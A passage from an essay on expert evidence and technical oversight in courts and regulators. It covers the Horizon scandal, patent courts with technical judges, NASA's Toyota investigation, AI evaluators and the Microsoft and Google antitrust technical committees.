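English law made this kind of mistake easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). After Parliament repealed the section, courts fell back on a presumption that computers "were operating correctly at the material time" (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*).

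A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But the prosecutor or the supplier usually holds that evidence. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024) points out that the defence may not know it exists. For example, a subpostmaster who had never heard of Fujitsu's error log could not specifically request it.

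The Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's support staff described faults and how to deal with them, finally reached a courtroom because about 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, devoted one trial in 2019 to 15 questions about Horizon. The Post Office had at first resisted handing over the log, arguing that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. The claimants eventually obtained thousands of entries, along with a much larger set of records on individual incidents.

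Each side had its own IT expert, Jason Coyne for the subpostmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office. In one of their four joint statements, they agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser also heard from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, who said that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses at first disputed parts of his account, but later had to correct their own evidence.

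The experts still disagreed about how much the bugs mattered. Worden considered Horizon robust and calculated that bugs were far too rare to explain the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because the evidence did not support its assumptions. His Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019 goes through the alleged bugs one at a time. He found that the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", that its successor's robustness was questionable, and that the version introduced in 2017 was much better.

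In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that there were still delays in reviewing about 100 further prosecutions, which the government's benefits department had brought with help from the Post Office.

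The presumption also appears to have stayed in force after the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in April 2025. The ministry's page still listed no outcome after the change of government in 2026.

Reform is difficult because a rule that made prosecutors prove the reliability of every device, even a shop till, could slow many cases in which nobody doubts the computer. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still calls for urgent change, and mentions a bug in the court service's own software that made evidence disappear. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argues that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date, because police now use AI systems whose outputs are uncertain even when nothing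 has broken. A new rule would also need to cover disclosure, because prosecutors who had to prove that Horizon worked could still have called a confident engineer and withheld the error log.

### Did access matter more than the judge's skill?

| | What the court had to understand | Who explained it | What people examined directly | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Altai* | Which parts of a program copyright protects | A court-appointed expert and party experts | The code of both programs | The trial judge overlooked part of the trade-secrets claim |
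| *Oracle* | What Google copied, and whether it had a choice | Party experts, and the judge's own experience | The code of Java and Android | The appeals court rejected the judge's view of the law |
| *Chun* | Whether a machine measured breath accurately | Party experts and the maker's programmer | Known samples, then the code | Both code reviews missed an adjustment |
| Horizon, early cases | Whether shortfalls were real | Mostly the Post Office and Fujitsu | Limited data from the defendant's branch | Courts convicted innocent people |
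| Horizon, 2019 | Whether bugs could cause shortfalls | Party experts and a former engineer | Error logs and incident records | The records came out years too late |

The Horizon cases best support the idea that access matters more than the judge's own technical skill. Misra in 2010 and the claimants in 2019 both had qualified experts, but the claimants' expert could search the records of what had gone wrong, while Misra's mostly could not. Fraser could decide the 2019 case without learning to program. *Chun* also supports the idea, since black-box tests had not revealed the buffer overflow, which was found only after Draeger opened its code.

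But much else had changed by 2019. The claimants had outside funding, experienced lawyers and a witness from inside Fujitsu. Fraser had a background in technical disputes and sat in the Technology and Construction Court, which specialises in them. His skill may have mattered a good deal, because Worden had the same records as Coyne and still called the system robust. A judge who deferred to Worden, or who missed the flaw in the calculation, might have found for the Post Office even with the whole error log in evidence.

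In *Oracle*, both sides had the code and excellent experts, but the courts still disagreed for a decade because the dispute was about law. In *Chun*, King thought the Alcotest reliable before anyone read the code, and access to the code did not change that main finding. In *Altai*, Davis's most valuable contribution was an explanation of what a program is, which Pratt could not have got from the code alone.

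Four well-known cases aren't enough to separate these influences, but they suggest that access matters most when the question is whether software makes mistakes, and when someone with a practitioner's knowledge has the time and freedom to look for them. Even then, it helps to question the people who built the system. Two firms read the Alcotest's code without noticing the fuel-cell adjustment, and the court learned of it because King had called Shaffer to testify.

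## What do experts lent to courts and regulators add?

The New Jersey court was lucky to hear from the right programmer. Some institutions try to depend less on luck by keeping specialists in-house, who can read the file from the first day and suggest whom to question. A few courts give engineers a judge's vote. Others borrow an engineer, known as a secondee, from a patent office or another agency for a few years. An American judge who wants a technical advisor has to find one first, while a judge whose court has its own engineers can ask one of them.

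### Engineers with a vote

In most German patent disputes, a regional court decides whether the defendant has infringed the patent, and the Federal Patent Court in Munich decides whether the patent is valid. When Kumar described the Munich court in 2021, more than half of its 102 judges were technically qualified. These judges generally have no law degree. Each needs a master's degree or the equivalent in a technical subject and at least five years' work in the field, and all of them used to be patent examiners. Like the legal judges, they are appointed for life, but they hear only cases in their own field. Three technical judges and two legal judges hear each challenge to a granted patent, so the technical judges can outvote the legal ones.

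Beate Schmidt, then the court's president, argued that this gives the legal judges a colleague who knows both the technology and the case, and whom they can question at any time. Schmidt added that an outside expert takes no part in the decision and so bears no responsibility for it.

Judges without technically trained colleagues can come to depend too heavily on a neutral expert, as Switzerland's experience shows. Until 2012, ordinary cantonal courts there shared 15 to 20 patent cases a year. Swiss law barred them from relying on the parties' experts for technical information, so they used neutral ones. Martin Lutz, a Swiss attorney whom Kumar quotes, described an "almost blind reliance on the findings of the court expert", and thought judges would probably accept even a largely mistaken opinion. Switzerland then created a national patent court with 27 part-time technical judges, one of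 whom sits on each trial panel with two legal judges.

A technical judge can also be wrong, and lawyers cannot cross-examine a judge. In Switzerland, if a technical judge has specific expertise in the subject of the dispute, the court puts that judge's expert opinion on the record and the parties can respond to it. The German court must send the parties its preliminary view of the case before the hearing, which gives their engineers time to find any mistakes.

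The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and serves most EU countries, uses engineers more sparingly. Its central division puts one technical judge beside two legal ones. Local divisions start with three legal judges and add a technical judge if a party or the panel asks. On appeal, two technical judges join three legal ones. Many of the technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, so the court must keep them away from cases that involve their clients. Switzerland has the same problem, and its small size makes it worse. Two Danish scholars, Clement Petersen and Jens Schovsbo, worry instead that a court made up entirely of patent specialists could develop tunnel vision and favour "technology-based values".

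Kumar thinks technical judges probably make better decisions, but points out that there are hardly any data. German patent judges' individual votes are secret. Switzerland changed too much at once in 2012 to isolate the effect of technical judges, because its new court brought in engineers and patent lawyers together and took cases away from judges who rarely heard one. Counting reversals would be awkward in Germany, since appeals from the Federal Patent Court go to a court staffed entirely by lawyers. The popularity of German patent litigation also proves little, because companies mostly come for the fast infringement rulings of the regional courts, which have no technical judges.

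Judges on the US patent office's appeal board must have scientific ability as well as legal knowledge. Matthew Sipe, a legal scholar, found signs that the Federal Circuit trusts the board's fact-finding more than that of trial judges with long patent experience. The board's skill may be one reason, but the law also requires the court to defer more to the board's findings of fact than to a trial judge's.

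### Examiners on loan in East Asia

Patent courts in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China keep the vote for legally trained judges and bring in engineers as staff:

| | Where the specialists come from | How they advise the judges | What the parties can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mostly the patent office, with some patent attorneys | Privately, and through questions in court | The questions, but not the private advice |
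| South Korea | Mostly the patent office | Through questions in court, and in the judges' deliberations | The questions, but not the deliberations |
| Taiwan | Mostly the patent office | In reports, through questions in court, and sometimes in deliberations | The questions, and since 2023 the report if the court agrees |
| China | Court staff, patent examiners on loan and part-time outsiders | In a written opinion, through questions in court, and in deliberations | The questions and the specialist's name, but not the written opinion |

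Taiwan used Japan and South Korea as models when it set up its Intellectual Property Court, according to Winkler Partners' *Technical examination officers at Taiwan’s IP Court*, which puts the number of technical examination officers at 13. Under the older rules in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *Related Laws & Regulations*, an officer could sort the parties' arguments, suggest which evidence the judge should examine and in what order, question witnesses, and help compile the tables attached to the judgment. With the presiding judge's permission, the officer could also attend the deliberations and give a technical view.

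Under the rules, an officer's statements were not evidence, so each side still had to prove its case. The court also had to let the parties argue about any specialist knowledge it learned from an officer before basing a judgment on it. But the officer's report stayed secret, so the parties could respond only to the parts the judge chose to mention.

An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2013) complained that parties might therefore see the officer as a "shadow judge". It added that the court's use of expert witnesses had dropped sharply since the officers arrived. The court had replaced expert witnesses, whom lawyers could question, with officers they could not question, which is what Judge Tashima feared about technical advisors in the United States.

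Reform took another ten years. Lai (2023), in *Court Should Aptly Disclose Potential Convictions*, reports that various industries praised the officers for raising the standard of patent trials, and describes a ruling that courts must disclose officers' views so that the parties can respond. A major revision of the law took effect on August 30, 2023, according to TIPLO's *Amended Intellectual Property Case Adjudication Act enforced to reinforce trade secrets protection* (2023). Courts may now release all or part of an officer's report if they consider it necessary. According to the law firm Lee and Li, they must also give the parties a chance for oral argument before adopting an officer's specialist advice. This is an improvement, but a party still can't insist on seeing the report. The Swiss rule is better, because disclosure there doesn't depend on whether the judge thinks it necessary.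 Japan had reformed its system in 2004, giving its research officials explicit power to ask questions in court and letting parties object to an official who might be biased.

The most visible effect of the Taiwanese system is a fall in expert witnesses, but that isn't evidence of how officers affect the accuracy of rulings. Comparing cases with and without an officer wouldn't settle that question, because judges call on officers when they find the technology hard. A court could learn more by assigning officers at random among cases of similar difficulty.

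### Do borrowed examiners side with the patent office?

A secondee from the patent office may have to advise on whether that office was wrong to grant a patent. The examiner who granted it could be a former colleague, and the secondee will probably go back to work at the office. Even a secondee with no wish to protect the office has learned to think as its examiners do, and may find their reasoning natural.

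The available figures don't suggest that seconded experts are blindly loyal to the patent office. In 2018 Taiwan's court overturned the office's decision in 23.2% of the cases it reviewed, wholly in 18 and partly in eight, according to the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office's *2018 Annual Report*. The main reason was disagreement over whether an invention involved an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person. Examiners judge this every day, and a loyal secondee could easily have helped a former colleague on it.

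But the rate can't rule out a milder bias. Nobody knows how many of the decisions were wrong, so 23.2% could be too low, too high or about right. It was the lowest rate in three years. In some cases the challengers had brought new evidence, so the court could overturn the office without contradicting anyone's earlier reasoning.

In Germany, three patent lawyers, Peter Hess, Tilman Müller-Stoy and Martin Wintermeier, counted the Federal Patent Court's validity rulings from 2010 to 2013 and found that it had struck down all or part of the patent in nearly 80% of them. Panels with a majority of former examiners were therefore willing to say that an examiner had made a mistake. But challengers mostly attack patents that look weak. The European Patent Office had also granted many of the challenged patents, so the judges were often correcting a different office from the one they had worked for.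 And because they had lifetime appointments, they had less to lose than a Taiwanese secondee who expects to go back.

The head of an agency can also apply pressure. The judges on the American appeal board work for the patent office. Kumar describes how a director who disliked a panel's decision could order a rehearing and add two like-minded judges, a practice critics call panel stacking.

### NASA and the Toyota throttle

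Regulators borrow experts too. By early 2010 Toyota had recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Some drivers blamed the electronics. A computer, rather than a cable, opened the throttle in these cars, and a computer fault might make a car speed up by itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had few people who could investigate this. Under pressure from Congress for an answer, it turned to NASA engineers, who had long experience with software that must not fail.

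Toyota let the NASA team read its source code, more than 280,000 lines, under tight security. The engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry. They ran programs that search code for common errors, built mathematical models of parts of the system, and tested the hardware. They also examined cars whose owners had complained, and exposed vehicles to strong electromagnetic radiation. But they had about ten months, and they didn't have the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. They relied on Toyota for some facts about the design.

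In February 2011 the team reported that it had found no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings drivers described. It also warned that no realistic amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that failing to find a cause did not show that the system was sound. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, who oversaw NHTSA, announced that there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, "period".

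LaHood's statement went well beyond the engineers' finding. The regulator had a practitioner's knowledge to draw on, but someone still had to turn a careful technical report into a public decision, and the caveat was left out. A reader can tell "we found no fault" from "there is no fault" without any software training.

A jury in Oklahoma heard a very different account in October 2013. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in 2007 when it sped off a highway and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had worked with a team in a guarded room for more than a year and a half, and had seen the monitor chip's code, which NASA did not have.

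Barr testified about the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite adjacent memory. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, without counting functions that call themselves, which could use still more. He also testified that NASA believed the main processor's memory could correct its own errors, when in the 2005 Camry it could not. A single corrupted bit could therefore stop a task that controlled the throttle and also ran several of the safety checks. When colleagues deliberately stopped the task in test cars, the throttle stayed open. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, one of the remaining safeguards would act only after the driver fully released the brake, which a frightened driver would be very unlikely to do.

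Toyota blamed driver error and said nobody had shown that the software caused this crash. Barr couldn't point to a particular corrupted bit in Bookout's car, because such a fault would leave no trace. The jury found for the plaintiffs, awarded $3 million and decided that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

The two investigations conflict less than they seem to. NASA was looking for a fault that would explain complaints from across the country, while the jurors had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. A verdict doesn't prove a technical theory, and Barr worked for the side his answer helped. But he had more time and more code than NASA, and could check information NASA had accepted from Toyota. A borrowed expert with no stake in the result may still depend on the company under investigation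 for basic facts.

NHTSA was still short of specialists after the NASA team left. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the agency had been justified in closing its investigation. But the committee recommended a standing panel of outside specialists in electronics, software and human behaviour, because it thought the agency couldn't realistically keep every kind of expert on staff.

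### Government staff inside AI companies

Governments have begun to build the same kind of capacity for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute hired technical staff to test models, and its early leaders included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. The EU AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, is staffed by permanent officials, contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. EU rules generally limit such loans to four years, and the lender usually keeps paying the expert's salary. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

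The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also lost other staff and stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

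Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want government evaluators to work inside AI companies. They published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, as Targeted News Service reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

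An evaluator on a company's premises can see powerful models while they are still used only internally, and can ask an engineer about an odd result the same afternoon. This access matters because evaluators may need to check what a company tells them, as NASA's team had to do with some of what Toyota told it. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that at present "the companies write their own rules".

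But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see things as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, moves them to another site after seven years at most. Even that may be too slow, since when the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, one interviewee had seen supervisors fall under a bank's influence within three weeks on the job. Rotating evaluators would help, and so would having a manager outside the company read their raw results as well as their conclusions.

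Experts' ties to former and future employers are harder to deal with. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, may own shares in them, and can earn far more there than in government. Disclosing these ties lets others discount an evaluator's opinion but doesn't give them a better one. Under US ethics rules, officials must already stay out of many matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency permits them to take part. A longer ban would give more protection but would leave experts further out of date. Even Collins fell behind the physicists he studied, and an AI researcher kept away from new models could fall behind within months. Banning evaluators from later taking jobs with companies they inspected seems better, though the government would have to pay enough for people to accept the ban.

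Permanent staff would reduce the problem of experts on loan leaving just as they have learned the job. Permanent staff also remember what a company promised last time, but they slowly lose touch with the technical work. A steady supply of experts on loan can correct this. The best arrangement is probably a permanent core with some specialists on loan, and written records that let a successor repeat each test.

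All this takes money and time. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, the American centre's whole budget would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for computing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. But the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so the secretary might have to use it before the evaluators were in place.

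## Who can check that a technology company obeys an order?

If the commerce secretary ordered a company to halt a model, someone would have to check that it had. Courts have faced this kind of problem for decades. A judge decides a case on evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge, and that work ends with a ruling. Checking that the losing company obeys can go on for years while its engineers keep changing the product, and most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

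A company can also obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. Suppose the judge in the hiring case orders the vendor to pass older and younger shop-floor applicants at the same rate. The vendor could comply by giving more of the older ones the lowest passing score. But recruiters mostly interview the applicants with the highest scores, so few of the older ones would get an interview.

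### Following an order to the letter

Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop making computer manufacturers take Internet Explorer with Windows 95. In December 1997, Microsoft offered manufacturers who didn't want the browser either a version of Windows more than two years old or a copy of the current version that would not start because all of Internet Explorer's files had been removed. Microsoft argued that the order left it no alternative, because Windows needed those files. Jackson had someone try Windows' own uninstall command on a court computer. The browser disappeared in under 90 seconds, and Windows still worked.

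Microsoft correctly replied that the command left most of the browser's code in place. Microsoft treated Internet Explorer as a set of files, while Jackson thought of it as something a customer could see and click on. His experiment took no technical skill and showed that a usable product was possible, but it couldn't settle what the order meant. In January 1998 Microsoft agreed to let manufacturers hide the browser. The D.C. Circuit threw out the order that June, in the same ruling that ended Lessig's appointment as special master.

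Some breaches are obvious to anyone who looks. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission it would show Windows users a screen for choosing a browser. An update in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million people did not see it over the next 14 months. Anyone setting up a new computer could have noticed, but the Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million.

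### Microsoft's technical committee

The US government brought a broader antitrust case against Microsoft in 1998, and Jackson eventually ordered the company to split in two, but an appeals court overturned that order. The two sides reached a settlement, which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved in November 2002. The settlement kept Microsoft whole but restricted its conduct for five years, so someone had to check that the company complied.

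The settlement gave much of this work to a technical committee of three software experts. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The members could read source code and interview employees, and by 2006 they had a staff of about 40. They tested versions of Windows before release, partly to see whether Windows would use another company's browser or media player when a customer had chosen one. A link for buying music in Windows XP had opened Internet Explorer even when the customer had chosen a different browser, and Microsoft changed it after the government objected.

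*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the Microsoft committee's success largely to its deep access, which included a presence at Microsoft's offices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, published the paper, whose contributors include people from DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, two Google competitors that would benefit from a powerful committee in the Google case. The paper's account of the access is probably sound, but whether the Microsoft committee succeeded depends on what one hoped it would achieve.

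The hardest part of the job concerned communications protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange messages. An office PC uses them to log in to a server, for example, or send a document to a printer. Microsoft had to license its protocols so that rivals could build servers that worked with Windows PCs as smoothly as its own. The settlement gave it nine months from November 2001 to make them available. But rivals could do little with a licence without a good description of the protocol, and Microsoft's first documents were full of gaps and mistakes.

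The settlement didn't specify how good the documents had to be, so the committee's engineers found ways to measure their quality. They tried to write working software from the documents alone, and compared the messages Windows sent with those the documents described. They recorded each mismatch as a separate fault and ranked it by seriousness. Microsoft accepted targets for how quickly it would respond, but soon fell behind. In 2006 it began rewriting the documents to a specification agreed with the committee, and the engineers went on to log thousands of faults.

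Kollar-Kotelly could follow this progress without understanding the protocols. At each hearing, she could ask how many faults remained and how many Microsoft had fixed since the last one. The numbers still needed some explanation, because the total could rise when the documents got worse or when the committee tested them more thoroughly. In January 2008, more than five years after the nine months had run out, she found the documents still incomplete and extended the parts of the order that were about to expire. The last parts of the order expired in May 2011.

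All this was expensive for Microsoft, which paid for the committee and at times had several hundred employees and contractors working on the documents. In a 2007 article, William Page and Seldon Childers described how the licensing rule had turned into a huge software project, and treated it as a warning to other courts. A few dozen companies took licences, and fewer sold products that used them. When the order expired, Windows still ran on roughly nine out of ten personal computers. Rival browsers had done much better by then, and the Department of Justice gave the order some of the credit, but they might have grown without it. A technical committee can find out whether a company is obeying an order, but it can't correct an order that requires the wrong thing.

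### The committee in the Google search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. He later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. His *Final Judgment* (2025) instead requires Google to share parts of its search index and user data with approved rivals and to supply them with search results and advertisements. A technical committee helps the plaintiffs enforce the order, which runs for six years from February 2026.

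| | Microsoft's committee | Google's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Members the company chooses | One | One |
| Required expertise | Software design and programming | Some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security |
| Who pays? | Microsoft | Google |
| Can the plaintiffs use its findings as evidence? | No | Yes, to enforce the judgment |
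| Can lawyers make members testify? | No | No |

The committee can interview Google's employees, copy documents, inspect equipment and study source code and algorithms. If it suspects that Google is trying to get around the judgment's "intended purposes", it must tell the plaintiffs immediately, even if Google has followed the judgment's exact wording. The plaintiffs can then use the committee's reports in court, so they don't have to prove everything again with other witnesses. But Google's lawyers can't cross-examine the people who wrote the reports. Judge Tashima had a similar worry about technical advisors, although Google will at least know what the committee has recommended and can object to it.

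Many of the judgment's requirements still have to be turned into numbers. Google must give qualified competitors search results with speed and reliability "functionally equivalent" to what its other customers get. Suppose every search takes 0.2 seconds for an ordinary customer, while for a competitor 90 searches out of 100 take 0.2 seconds and the other ten take three seconds. The median time is the same for both, but the competitor's average is 0.48 seconds, more than twice as long, so somebody has to decide which figure counts. Google also isn't responsible for delays caused by a competitor's own software, so an engineer may have to trace the ten slow searches to find out where the delay occurred.

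Another example is the limit on how much a rival can rely on Google's search results. In the first year, a qualified competitor can use them to answer at most 40% of its US searches, and the limit then falls over five years. Arnao and colleagues point out that companies don't commonly measure this share today. The judge will decide how quickly the limit falls and how to count the searches after consulting the plaintiffs and the committee.

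User data gives Google more room to comply without helping its rivals. Removing rare searches protects privacy, because an unusual search can identify the person who typed it, but rivals have the most to learn from searches they seldom see. Under a European law with a similar requirement, Google offered only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that this left out about 99% of distinct searches. Google had a genuine privacy reason and DuckDuckGo wanted the data, so a judge would struggle to tell from their arguments alone whether Google was being cautious or obstructive. In the American case, the plaintiffs will choose the privacy safeguards after consulting the committee.

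### Months of preparation

The judgment called for all five members within 60 days. Mehta appointed the first three on January 21, 2026, and the other two in May, more than three months late. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* describes their backgrounds:

- Tammy Savage, the chair, a former Microsoft executive chosen by the Department of Justice
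- Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive chosen by a group of states led by Colorado
- John Abowd, a Cornell economist chosen by Google
- Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist who studies online markets
- CJ Saretto, chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom, who worked at Microsoft until 2015

The first three members chose Bergemann and Saretto, and Google did not oppose them. Two of the five members have worked for Microsoft, whose search engine competes with Google's. The judgment bars anyone with a conflict of interest that could prevent them from acting fairly. It also bars anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before the appointment, unless the judge approves. An older job does not automatically disqualify a candidate, which is a sensible compromise if the committee needs people who know the industry.

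The first three members couldn't start until they had signed agreements on their services, confidentiality and protection against lawsuits. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the negotiations took until March 30. The committee had a legal right to read Google's code, but there was still no agreement on how it would do so. Google sent its first draft of a fourth agreement, on access to source code and algorithms, on April 14. Nobody had signed it when the plaintiffs reported on May 4, five months after the judgment.

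The plaintiffs also reported that Google had failed for a month to name an employee who could answer the committee's questions about data security. This is one side's account, though the same report includes facts that help Google. On April 27, the committee demanded documents about existing search contracts, and Google delivered a first batch within four days. The judge had also expected the committee to need a year to get started, so the delays were less surprising than the missed deadline suggests.

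*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) says that Google also reportedly haggled over committee members' pay and suggested making the jobs part-time. "Reportedly" is weak evidence, and a Google competitor helped fund the research behind the article. The plaintiffs' report confirms only that the parties were discussing how Google would pay the committee's bills and how much notice it should get before the committee hired staff.

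By August the committee was worried about recruitment. Its members and staff can't work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave, and the definition of a competitor includes companies with general AI chatbots. The Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposed a list of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. An AI engineer who joins the committee would have to wait a year after leaving to take many of the best-paid jobs in the field. The two sides also agreed to protect staff from having to testify about their work, but were still discussing who would cover the staff's legal costs if someone sued them.

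### How much should Google see?

Google has objected to the committee's powers from the start. In a September 2025 brief, it said the plaintiffs' proposal for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests was unreasonable (Google, 2025). It has also argued that it needs to be an "active participant" in the committee's work because the committee's advice will affect its main business.

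The sharpest dispute was about information from Google's rivals. A small search company that wants Google's data must show the plaintiffs and the committee how it plans to compete, and may not want Google to read the plan. Google argued that it couldn't respond properly to a recommendation without seeing everything the committee had considered, and that withholding any of it would deny Google due process. The plaintiffs wanted to disclose only what the committee had relied on for the important parts of its recommendation.

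In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29, Mehta mostly agreed with the plaintiffs. He thought that automatic access would deter rivals from speaking frankly, and trusted the committee to "separate the wheat from the chaff". Google can still ask for more and take unresolved objections to the judge. The ruling is reasonable, but Google may need evidence that the committee considered and rejected to show that the committee made a mistake, and it may not know what to ask for. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases had the same difficulty with Fujitsu's error log.

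In June, Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee itself, according to May (2026) in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In late October, the two sides were still arguing about how far the order goes. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained the plaintiffs' latest proposals went beyond what the court intended.

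An appeal could still end the arrangement. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The plaintiffs have also appealed, because they think the judge should have stopped Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

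In May, Judge Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing rules during the appeal because they were months from taking effect. The plaintiffs had told him in April not to expect any rival to receive data or search results under the order before late fall 2026 or early winter 2027. They must give 45 days' notice before that happens, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

Despite the delays, judges still seem to prefer supervising companies to breaking them up. In September 2026, a federal court in Virginia left Google's advertising technology business intact and required an antitrust monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). A forced sale is more drastic and can go wrong in other ways, but it leaves a court much less to check afterwards.

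### What the judge could leave to the committee

Mehta needed some working knowledge to write the Google order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains how he defined an AI product. The plaintiffs' definition covered anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google's definition could have excluded future products that weren't mobile apps. Mehta's definition covers products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. He had to know what the products do to see what was wrong with each proposal, but he didn't have to know how to build one.

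Google also persuaded Mehta that approved rivals should have to qualify again each year. The plaintiffs called this red tape and preferred audits when something looked suspicious. Mehta answered that a dishonest company may already have misused people's data by the time it is audited. Lawyers could argue this point without an engineer because it concerned incentives and timing.

The judge could not have found out for himself whether a data file was complete or why a rival's searches were slow. Answering those questions takes a practitioner's knowledge and long access to Google's systems. If the committee reports that Google is deliberately slowing searches and Google denies it, he will again have to choose between experts, this time without hearing the committee's members testify. He could make that choice easier by asking for a test that both sides can repeat.

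Mehta also learns what the committee knows mostly through the plaintiffs, who receive its reports and decide whether to act on them. He has called the committee an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department enforce the order, according to Courthouse News. If the department lost interest, the states could still bring a breach to court after consulting the department. Enforcement would be less certain under an order with a single government plaintiff, and a judge in that case might want the committee to report directly to the court.

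### An order against an AI developer

A similar order against an AI developer would need wider access, because it is hard to predict from source code what a trained model will do. The committee would have to run the model itself, which takes computing power as well as staff, and test the version that customers use. It would also need notice of every update. A developer could replace its model several times in the year that Mehta allowed for setting up Google's committee, so the judge should settle the terms of access before the order takes effect.

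The order would also need a measurable target. Suppose the hiring vendor must keep the gap in pass rates between age groups within five percentage points, and reports that the tool passed 55% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones. If those figures come from 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 19 points in favour of the younger group to 9 points in favour of the older one. With 2,000 people in each group, it runs from about 2 to 8 points in favour of the younger group, which still doesn't show that the vendor has met the target. The judge should specify how much data the vendor must supply and who loses if the result is unclear.

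The vendor shouldn't know the test cases in advance, or it could train the model to do well on those alone. Volkswagen built diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring the cars on the road, where one model emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In the hiring case, an overseer could similarly look at real applications and count who gets an interview. That would expose a vendor that passed older applicants but gave them the lowest scores.

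## What happens when non-experts supervise AI in experiments?

Courts seldom learn for certain which expert was right, but experimenters can choose questions whose answers they already know. They show people an AI system's arguments or finished work, then count how often those people get the answer right. In some experiments, an overseer hears both sides and decides, as in a trial. In others, the overseer checks an AI system's output without hearing anyone argue against it, like the recruiter in the hiring case.

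### How debate and consultancy work

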